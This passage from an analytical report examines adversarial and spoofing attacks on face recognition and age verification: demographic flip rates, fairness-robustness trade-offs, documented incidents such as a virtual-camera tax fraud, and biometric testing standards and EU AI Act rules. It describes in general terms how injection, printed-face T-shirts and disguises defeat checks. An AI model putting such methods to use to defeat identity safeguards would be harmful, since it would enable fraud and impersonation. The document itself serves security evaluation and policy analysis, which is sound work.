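Makeup is closer to what a real person might try. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven age-estimation models with a threshold of 13, the minimum age on many online platforms. They used software to add beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick to photographs of children under 13. Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of children a model correctly placed under 13 in the original photograph but placed at 13 or over in the altered one.

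Stubble flipped 20.8% of these children on average and lipstick 9.9%. The rates varied widely between models. On the FairFace photographs, stubble flipped 61.4% of the children for MiVOLO and 1.4% for LLaVA-1.6. The next table gives the flip rates by race on those photographs, averaged over the seven models.

| Children labelled as | Drawn stubble | Lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 24.0% | 10.1% |
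| Black | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| Latino | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| White | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| East Asian | 13.9% | 6.1% |

A flip means that a child gets past a safeguard, so a group with a higher flip rate is less protected. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes. The difference was clearest for eye makeup (4.8% against 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%). It was only 1.3 points for stubble, and Sarridis and colleagues give no margins of error for the groups.

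The stubble was a crude overlay, not optimised against any model. When the researchers used an image generator to add more realistic beards, the average flip rate rose to 36.3%. They did not test real children wearing makeup, and a platform may also use other signals, such as account activity. The weakness looks fairly easy to reduce. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small classifier on MiVOLO's internal features, with altered pictures making up 1% of the examples of younger children. Under the most harmful of the four changes, it recognised 59.2% of these children as under 13 with ordinary training and 93.0% with a training method meant to discourage such shortcuts.

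### Tests that involve identity

For a face matcher, the boundary is the match threshold T, and most operators use one threshold for everyone. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that similarity scores are distributed differently in different groups, so a single threshold can produce different error rates. This could make some people easier to impersonate. Suppose T is 0.60, and two strangers typically score 0.10 if both belong to group A and 0.25 if both belong to group B. An impersonator has to raise the score by 0.50 in group A but only 0.35 in group B. However, a small change to the image might move the score less in group B. To learn which group is easier to attack, researchers would have to run the same optimised attack on faces from each group, using the same matcher.

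Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *FairDeFace*, came close to testing whether some groups are easier to attack. They compared seven methods of hiding who is in a photograph, using collections balanced by race and gender, and checked whether a matcher could still recognise the person. Only one method, Fawkes, makes small computed changes that count as adversarial, while the other six pixelate, corrupt, average or replace the face.

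Fawkes gave very little protection in one-to-one comparisons. Even at its strongest setting, it stopped ArcFace from matching the altered photograph to the person in only 1.1% of cases in one collection and 3.9% in another. Success rates this low make the study's test for bias hard to interpret. The test flags a gap when one group's success rate is below a set fraction of another's, from 80% in the most lenient version to 98% in the strictest. Even the most lenient version would flag rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, although nearly everyone in both groups would still be recognisable. The researchers acknowledge that such ratios exaggerate bias in systems that perform poorly.

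The inventors of Fawkes intended it for a different situation, in which someone builds a recognition system from altered photographs and then uses it on ordinary ones. When Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tried this, 31% to 37% of identifications failed, compared with 15% to 17% when no photographs were altered. The groups Fawkes protected least also changed. In one-to-one comparisons, it protected Black men less than others in both collections. In identification, it protected white and Indian men least in one collection and Asian people least in the other. Fawkes also failed to process 51% of the photographs in one collection because its face detector did not find a face, and these failures often affected Asian women and Black men disproportionately.

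Other evidence suggests that some minority faces are harder to attack. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Rosenberg and colleagues that adversarial tools for hiding faces must make larger changes to protect minority groups as effectively as the majority. Kim and colleagues' synthetic faces almost never matched targets from the mostly non-white FairFace collection when the attack did not use scores from Amazon's service. FairFace differs from the other collections in more than race, but Kim and colleagues' explanation is that models agree less about such faces, which would weaken any attack that relies on transfer. In the test of AI assistants, Zhang and colleagues had less success with Black celebrities, although each racial group had only two or three people.

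Being harder to attack can help or hurt a person, depending on who alters the picture. It protects someone whom a thief wants to impersonate, but a protester who wants to avoid recognition must wear a more conspicuous disguise or accept a greater chance that it fails.

### Where the studies disagree

| Study | What the system did | Change to the picture | Who fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Sorted faces by age | Optimised attacks | Black people |
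| Jaiswal and colleagues | Estimated gender, age and smiling | Stock filters | Mostly Black people, but East Asian men with one service |
| Dooley and colleagues | Detected faces | Simulated noise, blur and weather | Older, darker-skinned and masculine-looking people |
| Sarridis and colleagues | Checked whether children were under 13 | Drawn stubble and makeup | Indian and Black children, and girls |
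| Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues | Matched faces | Six hiding methods and Fawkes | Often Black men, but it varied by method and collection |

Black people and people with darker skin fared worse in nearly all of the studies. The results for gender are less consistent. Men did worse in face detection and girls in age checks, while in the commercial audit the result depended on the vendor. The results for Asian people are also mixed. Nanda and colleagues found them more robust than others, and East Asian children had the lowest flip rates for every kind of makeup, but East Asian men had the lowest accuracy on Amazon's service when the pictures were grainy.

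Some of this disagreement is expected, since lipstick on a child and snow in front of a camera test different weaknesses. The race labels in UTKFace are also uncertain. Dooley and colleagues write that an algorithm assigned them and people then checked them, while Sarridis and colleagues describe them as self-reported.

None of the five studies compared how often an optimised attack gets people from different groups past a commercial face matcher. Nanda and colleagues used optimised attacks, but on age classifiers. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tested matching, but with only one adversarial method. The other three used noise, filters or makeup and did not test matching. The largest physical trial had 20 wearers, too few to compare groups. There is good evidence that face analysis is less stable for some people, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could impersonate them more easily.

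### When fairness and robustness conflict

A developer may want to train away a gap between groups, but improving either fairness or robustness can reduce the other. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between categories, both on ordinary images and under attack. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite effect, in which training a model to have the same error rate in every group makes it easier to attack.

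Their explanation starts with two groups of points on a line. The narrow group is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide group at +1 with a standard deviation of K. The classifier puts everything below a threshold θ in the narrow group and everything above it in the wide one. The two groups have the same error rate when

θ = −1 + 2/(K + 1).

With K = 5, this gives a threshold of −0.67. The threshold with the fewest errors overall is 0.79. The table compares the two, using the researchers' formulas and an attacker who can move a point by 0.1.

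| | Fewest errors overall (θ = 0.79) | Equal error rates (θ = −0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the narrow group | 3.6% | 36.9% |
| Errors in the wide group | 48.4% | 36.9% |
| Narrow group: right, but wrong after an attack | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Wide group: right, but wrong after an attack | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Equalising the errors requires moving the threshold into the dense middle of the narrow group, where many points then lie just on the correct side of it. This makes attacks easier only in that group, on which the original classifier was most accurate. Training for robustness instead moves the threshold away from the narrow group's centre.

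Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that sorted UTKFace photographs by ethnicity. As they strengthened the fairness requirement, the average distance between an image and the decision boundary shrank, and the share of correct answers that an attack could reverse rose by up to 9%. Capping the loss for any one image reduced the effect, because a few badly misclassified faces then shifted the boundary less.

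This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' toy case, in which a better line removed the robustness bias without losing accuracy, because the two labels did not overlap and the line could avoid the crowded areas. Tran and colleagues also treat the group and the label as the same thing, as in predicting ethnicity, whereas a face matcher predicts neither.

A matcher's threshold can create a similar conflict. If a system too often fails to recognise members of one group, the operator can set a lower threshold for them. The system will then wrongly reject fewer of them, but an impersonator will also need a smaller change to pass as one of them.

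## Records of real attacks, and what practitioners report

Researchers devised the printed glasses, infrared laser and altered portraits, and they had nothing to steal from the systems they fooled. A criminal wants money or access and usually takes the easiest way to get it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, therefore looked for evidence that anyone outside research uses adversarial examples.

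Apruzzese and colleagues began by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A keyword search can miss relevant incidents, though, since a news report about a fraud is unlikely to use either term.

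### A month of phishing pages

They then examined a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page to find elements such as logos and login forms, and passes the page to a human analyst when the results are inconclusive. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and its results were inconclusive for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

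The 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. The most common were an unusual style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and 13 left out the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the tactics took little effort, were effective and were unlikely to come from gradient computations, though they could not be certain.

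The researchers' method would also have missed the most successful attacks, because analysts would not have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. An optimised attack can cause this kind of confident error, as with the panda that a model labelled a "gibbon". The researchers also judged the screenshots by eye, so they would have missed changes too faint to see.

### Several defences, and the cost of getting past them

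Facebook has four defences against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from that of normal users, such as posting too fast. The last is the image classifier that researchers like to attack, which examines the content. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which defence stopped them, and Facebook may respond with a ban, a puzzle to solve or nothing for a while. An attack that learns from thousands of quick queries would probably fail at the first defence. A staffed border gate also has several defences around its matcher, but a cheap door camera may have almost none.

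Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability that each page was phishing, and a page evaded a detector if this was below 0.1. Four teams got every page past every detector, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, but it is a poor guide to the skill and time involved. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two specialists who submitted their last pages on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how others did.

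Researchers rarely measure that kind of cost. Of 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Among these, 63% used image data and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals are known to be active. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

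### What access practitioners give outsiders

Many attacks need access that an outsider may not have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about outsiders' access to their systems. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

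The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares the answers with the number of queries needed by the black-box attacks in 11 research papers.

| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
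| Unlimited | 15.6% | Any of the 11 would work |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Allowing fewer than 100 queries would stop nine of the 11 attacks. A further 7.4% of practitioners let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results. A police camera in a street is similar, since anyone can walk past it but nobody learns their score. An attacker would have to develop the pattern on another system and hope that it also works on the camera's system.

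The 4.1% figure probably understates the risk of white-box attacks, because 48.1% of the practitioners adapt someone else's model, which an attacker may also be able to download. The survey covered AI of all kinds, including systems for cars and healthcare, so its percentages may not hold for face recognition. Grosse and colleagues add that practitioners reported only the channels they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

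### Whether an attacker needs a small change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most research on defences studied a problem that real attackers don't face. The team included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this research. In well over 50 papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small budget ε. The team searched for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

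Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video oddly or add a thick border to get it past copyright software, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can create an image from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

For face recognition, Gilmer and colleagues imagined a group of banned people who want to get any one member into a building with cameras and guards. They can choose whoever is easiest to disguise, and any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Someone unlocking a stolen phone has to fool only the software, but an attacker who has to impersonate a particular person in front of a guard would prefer a good prosthetic mask to glasses with a computed adversarial pattern, because the mask can fool the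 guard as well.

Two later attacks come closer to needing a small change. The altered photographs that misled AI assistants have to look ordinary to the user, and an employee who enrols a portrait that also matches an outsider needs it to look like the employee. But both attacks can work with some visible noise, so they don't refute the argument. The argument applies mainly to using robust accuracy against small changes as a measure of security, and it doesn't rule out the threat from computed patches and glasses, which can change part of a face as much as the attacker likes.

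### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper they first posted in 2023, compare what attacks cost a company with what a robust model costs it. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy it would lose by becoming robust. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The average cost per input is then

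ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)cₙ + p·cₐ

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)cₙ + p(1 − A + z)cₐ.

The robust model is the better choice when p(A − z)cₐ is greater than (1 − p)z·cₙ. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z < pA. With an accuracy (A) of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs (p), the robust model's loss of accuracy (z) must be less than 0.95 percentage points.

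In Bunzel's comparison, robust CIFAR-10 classifiers lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on unattacked images. If a face matcher with 95% accuracy lost as much, and a successful attack cost the same as an ordinary error, the robust model would be worth using only if at least 8% of all inputs were attacks. If a successful attack cost 1,000 times as much, the threshold would fall to about one input in 11,500. A cost ratio of that size is plausible for a bank, where an ordinary error may mean a second selfie and a successful attack may mean a stolen loan. The calculation overstates the benefit of robust models, because it ignores the cost of training them and because the best one on CIFAR-10 still fails on about a quarter of attacked images.

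Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should protect the system around the model instead. Companies can require a second proof of identity, retrain the model regularly so that attacks soon go out of date, and have people carefully recheck a random sample of decisions. The sample also gives an upper limit on p. If a check of 300 decisions finds no attack, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To show that p is below one in 11,500, an operator would have to check about 34,500 decisions and find no attack, and the checkers would have to be able to recognise one.

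Raff and colleagues make an exception to their general advice for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They say these organizations should consider robust models because attackers have much to gain from targeting them. They also think robust models are most useful where attackers can get hold of the model, either through a data theft or by taking apart a product they own. These exceptions cover border agencies, police forces, banks and phone makers, so the general advice doesn't settle whether face recognition systems should use robust models.

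### Eight alleged cases

The same paper reviews eight well-known examples of supposedly real attacks. Most come from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort or that they could not trace to another source.

| Case | What happened | How Raff and colleagues class it |
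|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Outsiders added text from the product's list of trusted files to malware | Disclosed to the company, not confirmed in criminal use |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to design attacks | Disclosed to the company, and other parts of the filter still worked |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Academic, with no clear reason for a criminal to do it |
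| Speaker recognition | Researchers played a computed sound while someone spoke | Academic, and other safeguards would stop it |
| Hat sticker | Komkov and Petiushko's trial | Academic, and easier ways exist to hide a face |
| Exposed face recognition data | A company left its code and training data open to anyone | A basic security lapse that could have enabled white-box attacks |
| Chinese tax fraud | Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes | Real, but preventable without a robust model |
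| Bing and Google | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | Nobody needed machine learning for it |

Of these cases, only the tax fraud was theft by deceiving a model. The Cylance attackers were not criminals, but the weakness was still real, and Raff and colleagues agree that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. The hat sticker would draw a guard's attention, but that objection doesn't apply at an unattended gate.

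### The tax fraud and other face recognition cases

MITRE (2023) cites the tax fraud as proof that attacks on AI are already happening, and calls it an "adversarial attack" that cost over $77 million. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, describes the method. The attackers generated a video of the victim and played it through a virtual camera app, which feeds a file to software in place of the live picture. The tax system's face recognition accepted the video. According to PromptRiskDB, two attackers ran the scheme, which began in 2018, and had set up a shell company to send invoices to supposed clients.

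This was an injection attack, and the records describe no adversarial perturbation. The matcher correctly matched the face to the victim, so a matcher with perfect robust accuracy would have accepted the video too. For this reason, Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key.

ATLAS also lists exercises, which are easy to mistake for crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes one in which MITRE's own testers attacked a commercial face identification service. They combined ordinary hacking steps, such as finding valid accounts, with adversarial methods to try to get a person identified as someone else. *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, in the trade publication Mobile ID World, describes another entry, from iProov, a company that sells identity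 checks. In it, the attacker replaces a phone's camera feed during a customer check.

### Jake Moore's demonstrations

In early 2026, the security company ESET described two tests by Jake Moore, its global cybersecurity adviser. In the first, he used AI-generated images and free software to create the face of a person who does not exist. A bank's identity check accepted the face as genuine, and he opened a real account with it. He then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked that method.

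In the second, Moore had himself added to a watchlist at a busy London railway station and walked through the monitored area. Face-swap software replaced his face in the camera feed with that of the actor Tom Cruise, and the system, which British police also use, did not flag him.

Neither test was a crime, and ESET mentions no adversarial perturbation in either. The bank test is more worrying, because a fraudster applying from home controls the camera and could do the same. The station test relied on swapping the face in the camera feed, which a wanted person walking past cannot do. The matcher apparently received a picture of Tom Cruise and correctly found that he was not on the list. ESET does not explain how the software got between the camera and the matcher, or whether the system flagged Moore when he walked past without the swap. ESET also uses the article to advertise Moore's talk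 at a security conference, and does not give the number of attempts for either test.

The table sets these cases side by side.

| Event | Kind | How the system received a false face | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax fraud | Crime | Generated video through a virtual camera | None described |
| MITRE's test of a face identification service | Exercise | Physical attack in front of the camera | Yes |
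| iProov's scenario | Exercise | Replaced camera feed | None described |
| Moore's bank account | Demonstration | AI-generated face | None described |
| Moore's walk through the station | Demonstration | Face swap in the camera feed | None described |

### What the silence is worth

A computed pattern could have fooled a face recognition system without anyone knowing. When a banned spectator avoids being recognized, the system records an ordinary visitor or nothing at all. When an impostor gets through a gate, the log contains a normal entry by the enrolled person, which looks wrong only if that person complains. Even with the picture, an investigator might not be able to tell a computed pattern from a lucky guess, and Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

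Companies also publish little about the attacks they do notice. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) assembled only 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new research, and found that published accounts leave out crucial facts about the company and its system. Surveys have not filled the gap. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI, but a "yes" could refer to a photograph held up to a camera or to a computed pattern. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers centred on 50 on a scale from 1 to 100 and were too uninformative to use.

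The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when each attack is more likely to become public. If each attack has a chance q of becoming public, the chance that none of n attacks does is (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose half of all successful thefts with a computed pattern would become public, because someone loses money and investigates. Five such thefts would then all stay unknown only about 3% of the time, so having no known cases would be good evidence that they are very rare. If only one in 10,000 successful attempts to avoid recognition became public, there would still be a 5% chance of no known cases after 30,000 of them. The lack of known cases is therefore much better evidence that impersonation for money is rare than that people rarely avoid recognition.

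It is also evidence about how much effort attacks take. The tax fraud faced the same obstacles to detection and reporting but still became public, and its method required no knowledge of the matcher. Attackers elsewhere also seem to find easier ways in. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern. Berlin also argued that many of the more common attacks already get past detection. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) includes, among its examples of recent malicious attacks on AI, attacks on the computers that host AI systems rather than on the models.

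*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder had used gradients to evade a network's defences. The citation adds no new evidence because it relies on the earlier search, and it concerns network traffic rather than vision systems.

Attackers may use adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can try random changes and keep whichever works best. The phishers who blurred logos also altered an input on purpose to mislead a model, with some success. Criminals therefore do attack image classifiers, but the methods researchers have identified are simple.

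Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way to break in. Better checks for photographs, masks and injected video would have that effect on face recognition, because they make the simpler attacks harder without correcting errors in the matcher.

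## What biometric systems are required to withstand

A company that sells face recognition can usually show test results for the matcher's accuracy on ordinary photographs. It may also have results for the checks that detect photographs and masks in front of the camera, and fake video that bypasses the camera. These tests barely cover adversarial patterns. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but its rules for face recognition will not apply until December 2027, and they leave out most uses in which an impostor has something to gain.

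### Two error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, the check for false objects in front of the sensor. Its definition of an attack, which Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) quote in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, covers anything that someone presents to the sensor in order to interfere with the system, including glasses with a computed pattern. The standard gives the detector two error rates:

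APCER = attacks that the detector accepts as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine users whom the detector flags as attackers / all genuine users.

APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Neither is very informative alone, since a detector that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero but a BPCER of 100%. Testers also report the APCER separately for each type of object used in an attack. A detector that stops all of 900 printed photographs and none of 100 masks has an overall APCER of 10%, but its APCER for masks is 100%.

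The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures the whole system, as the share of impersonation attempts that end in a match with the victim. Ibsen and colleagues cite rates above 90% for printed photographs and screens shown to matchers without a detector. They add that more accurate matchers tend to be more vulnerable to these attacks, presumably because they recognise the victim better in a photograph. Older matchers did worse against computed patterns, so a more accurate matcher may reduce that risk while increasing the risk from photographs and screens.

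### What zero successful attacks proves

If a laboratory makes 150 attempts with silicone masks and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that each attempt's chance of success is below about 2%, but it can't conclude that the chance is zero. If the chance were 2%, the probability of 150 failures in a row would be 0.98^150, or about 5%.

| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
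|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the laboratory used ten masks 15 times each, and each mask either always worked or never did, like the road-sign patterns, the success rate for masks of that kind could still be as high as 26%.

An attacker who makes 35 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has about an even chance of getting in, so a limit on attempts matters as much as the error rate. Test results also apply only to the type of attack tested: 150 failed attacks with silicone masks put no upper limit on how often printed glasses would work.

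### Recent results for photographs, screens and masks

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 detectors, and Biometric Update reported the results in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something, such as turn their head. The other 12 were passive and only analysed the images. Eight of the passive detectors met the department's limit for false alarms, but only one of the 12 met its limit for missed attacks. The table shows that detector and two of the best active ones.

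| Detector | Type | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) | Attacks accepted (APCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Below 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Unnamed | Active | About 6% | 0% |

The unnamed detector stopped every attack but turned away about one genuine user in 17, just over the department's limit of 5%. Biometric Update does not give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the share of attacks the detector would miss.

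Detectors' results varied more in an earlier round of the department's tests, described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Four detectors stopped every attack, while one missed 88% of the screens and printouts. The median miss rate for those attacks was 2%. Error rates also varied considerably with the type of smartphone, so a result for one phone may not hold for another.

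### What NIST measures

NIST's recognition tests measure false matches and misses among people who were not trying to cause an error. By September 2023, NIST had listed 17 reports on face recognition and face analysis. They cover subjects including face masks, twins, demographic differences, paperless travel and morphs, but none is devoted to patterns computed to fool a recognition system.

The closest test is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which covers presentation attack detection. It ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 algorithms were meant to detect impersonation, and 27 were also meant to detect evasion, NIST's word for dodging. Algorithms from many developers did well on printed photographs, screens, protective face masks and flexible silicone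 masks. On some other types of attack, every algorithm had high error rates.

NIST's test excluded detectors that use depth cameras, infrared light or interaction with the user, so the results understate what a well-equipped gate could do. They may also overstate the software's performance, because published work had already described every type of attack and developers could have prepared. NIST kept some of the types secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a computed pattern was among them.

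Ngan and colleagues also compared how often the algorithms wrongly flagged genuine users of different races and sexes. The comparison measures inconvenience to those users, not how easily an attacker could impersonate them.

### Faces on T-shirts

A detector can pass familiar tests and fail on a new object, such as a T-shirt with a face printed on it. The definition in ISO/IEC 30107-3 is broad enough to include these shirts, and European border authorities had already named them as a possible threat. But laboratories choose which objects to test, and developers had mostly trained their detectors on photographs, screens and masks.

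Ibsen and colleagues used 1,608 images of people wearing shirts printed with computer-generated faces. The images covered 100 shirts and eight wearers, with at least two wearers for each shirt, and each wearer posed in eight ways. The researchers first tested whether face detectors would find the printed face, and three public detectors did so more than 99% of the time on average.

When the wearer stood normally, the detectors found both the real face and the printed one every time. The real face reliably went undetected only when the wearer covered it with their hands, which reduced its detection rate to 8%. With a medical mask, the rate was still 97%. If the system selects the printed face, a match is likely. The group's earlier work measured an IAPAR of about 99% on two matchers when the attacker knew the reference photograph, for instance from a stolen identity document.

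The shirts carried ordinary printed faces with no optimised pattern, so the failure was in the check for false objects. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) reports that some leading detectors trained on popular benchmarks did not generalise well to the shirts. The best of five methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that when set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it missed about one shirt in eight and flagged about one genuine person in eight.

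Ibsen and colleagues then tried a much simpler check that uses the whole picture, whereas most detectors use only the cropped face. It finds both the person and the face, then measures how far the top of the face lies below the top of the person. A face at chest height indicates an attack. This check separated all the shirts from all the genuine presentations.

The perfect score calls for some caution because the researchers chose the best cut-off from the same data, and the 152 genuine presentations came from only 19 people in front of a plain white wall. Even with no false alarms among 19 people, the check could still wrongly flag up to 15% of people. It also assumes only one person is in the picture, and it would miss a shirt held up in front of the wearer's face, although an ordinary detector might catch that.

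An attacker could also use an adversarial pattern against this check, because the check depends on a program that detects people. Ibsen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which patterns on T-shirts hid the wearer from one such program 57% of the time. Ibsen and colleagues did not test a shirt with both a face and such a pattern. A gate could block this attack by refusing entry whenever it detects a face but no person.

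### Whether these detectors would catch a computed pattern

Presentation attack detectors would probably catch some adversarial attacks, since a phone held near the mouth is a screen and paper glasses may have the same print texture as a paper photograph. But detectors usually look for traces of particular objects, such as the interference stripes that a camera records from a screen. They may miss someone in patterned glasses or a hat with a sticker, because the camera sees a living face with one odd accessory. They may also miss an infrared laser, which adds no object to the face.

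The operator can't reject everything unusual, because honest users also wear glasses, hats and makeup. A stricter setting that caught more patterned glasses would also reject more of these people, raising BPCER. The detector is often a neural network too, and an attacker can compute an input to fool it, as Cao and colleagues did with coloured light. In the Ghost Attack trial, three open detectors accepted most recordings of a laptop screen even without the illusion.

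The trials of printed glasses, hat stickers and forehead patches tested only the matcher, so their success rates are upper limits for a system that also has a working detector. Nobody will know how far below those limits the true rates lie until a laboratory tests the same wearers against both the matcher and the detector.

### Injection attack detection

Testing with masks does little to show whether a system can withstand an attacker who bypasses the camera, as in the Chinese tax fraud. The European standards body CEN covers such attacks in a 2024 technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099).

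The specification distinguishes the instrument used in an attack, such as a deepfake video, from the method of injecting it into the system, such as a virtual camera. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (SIS, 2026), the Swedish edition, gives guidance on detecting injection attacks and planning a test. It does not cover presentation attacks, which are covered by ISO/IEC 30107, or the evaluation of cryptographic protections such as secure chips.

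A check that recognises a virtual camera would stop an adversarial image whatever it contains. A check that looks for signs of a deepfake would find less evidence in a real photograph with a faint perturbation. Checking where the data came from therefore protects better against altered image files. Neither check helps if the system accepts uploaded portraits, because an attacker can then submit the altered file the normal way.

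Laboratories have only recently started offering tests of injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta, an American testing company, launched one in June 2026. An international successor to that European specification, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that specialists in biometrics and in information security are writing it together, starting from the European specification. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the first working draft in April 2025.

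### Article 15 of the AI Act

These standards are binding only if a law, regulator or contract refers to them. The AI Act imposes duties, but only on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires such systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their outputs. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the text also calls adversarial examples.

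Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, no maximum attack success rate and no test. It requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) could argue that a guard or a good spoof check is enough and that the matcher itself need not be robust. Raff and colleagues give most companies similar advice. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require it to declare the system's resistance to attack. A police force may therefore receive a false match rate but no figure for how often computed patterns fool the system.

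Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. tried to connect the legal terms with the machine-learning ones, and found that the provisions have shortcomings that standards and benchmarks would have to address.

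### Which biometric uses count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification. *Annex I*, an extract from that list by the civil liberties group Statewatch, shows that it excludes one-to-one checks whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. One-to-many searches are included only if they are remote, which broadly means that the person takes no active part. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples.

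| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
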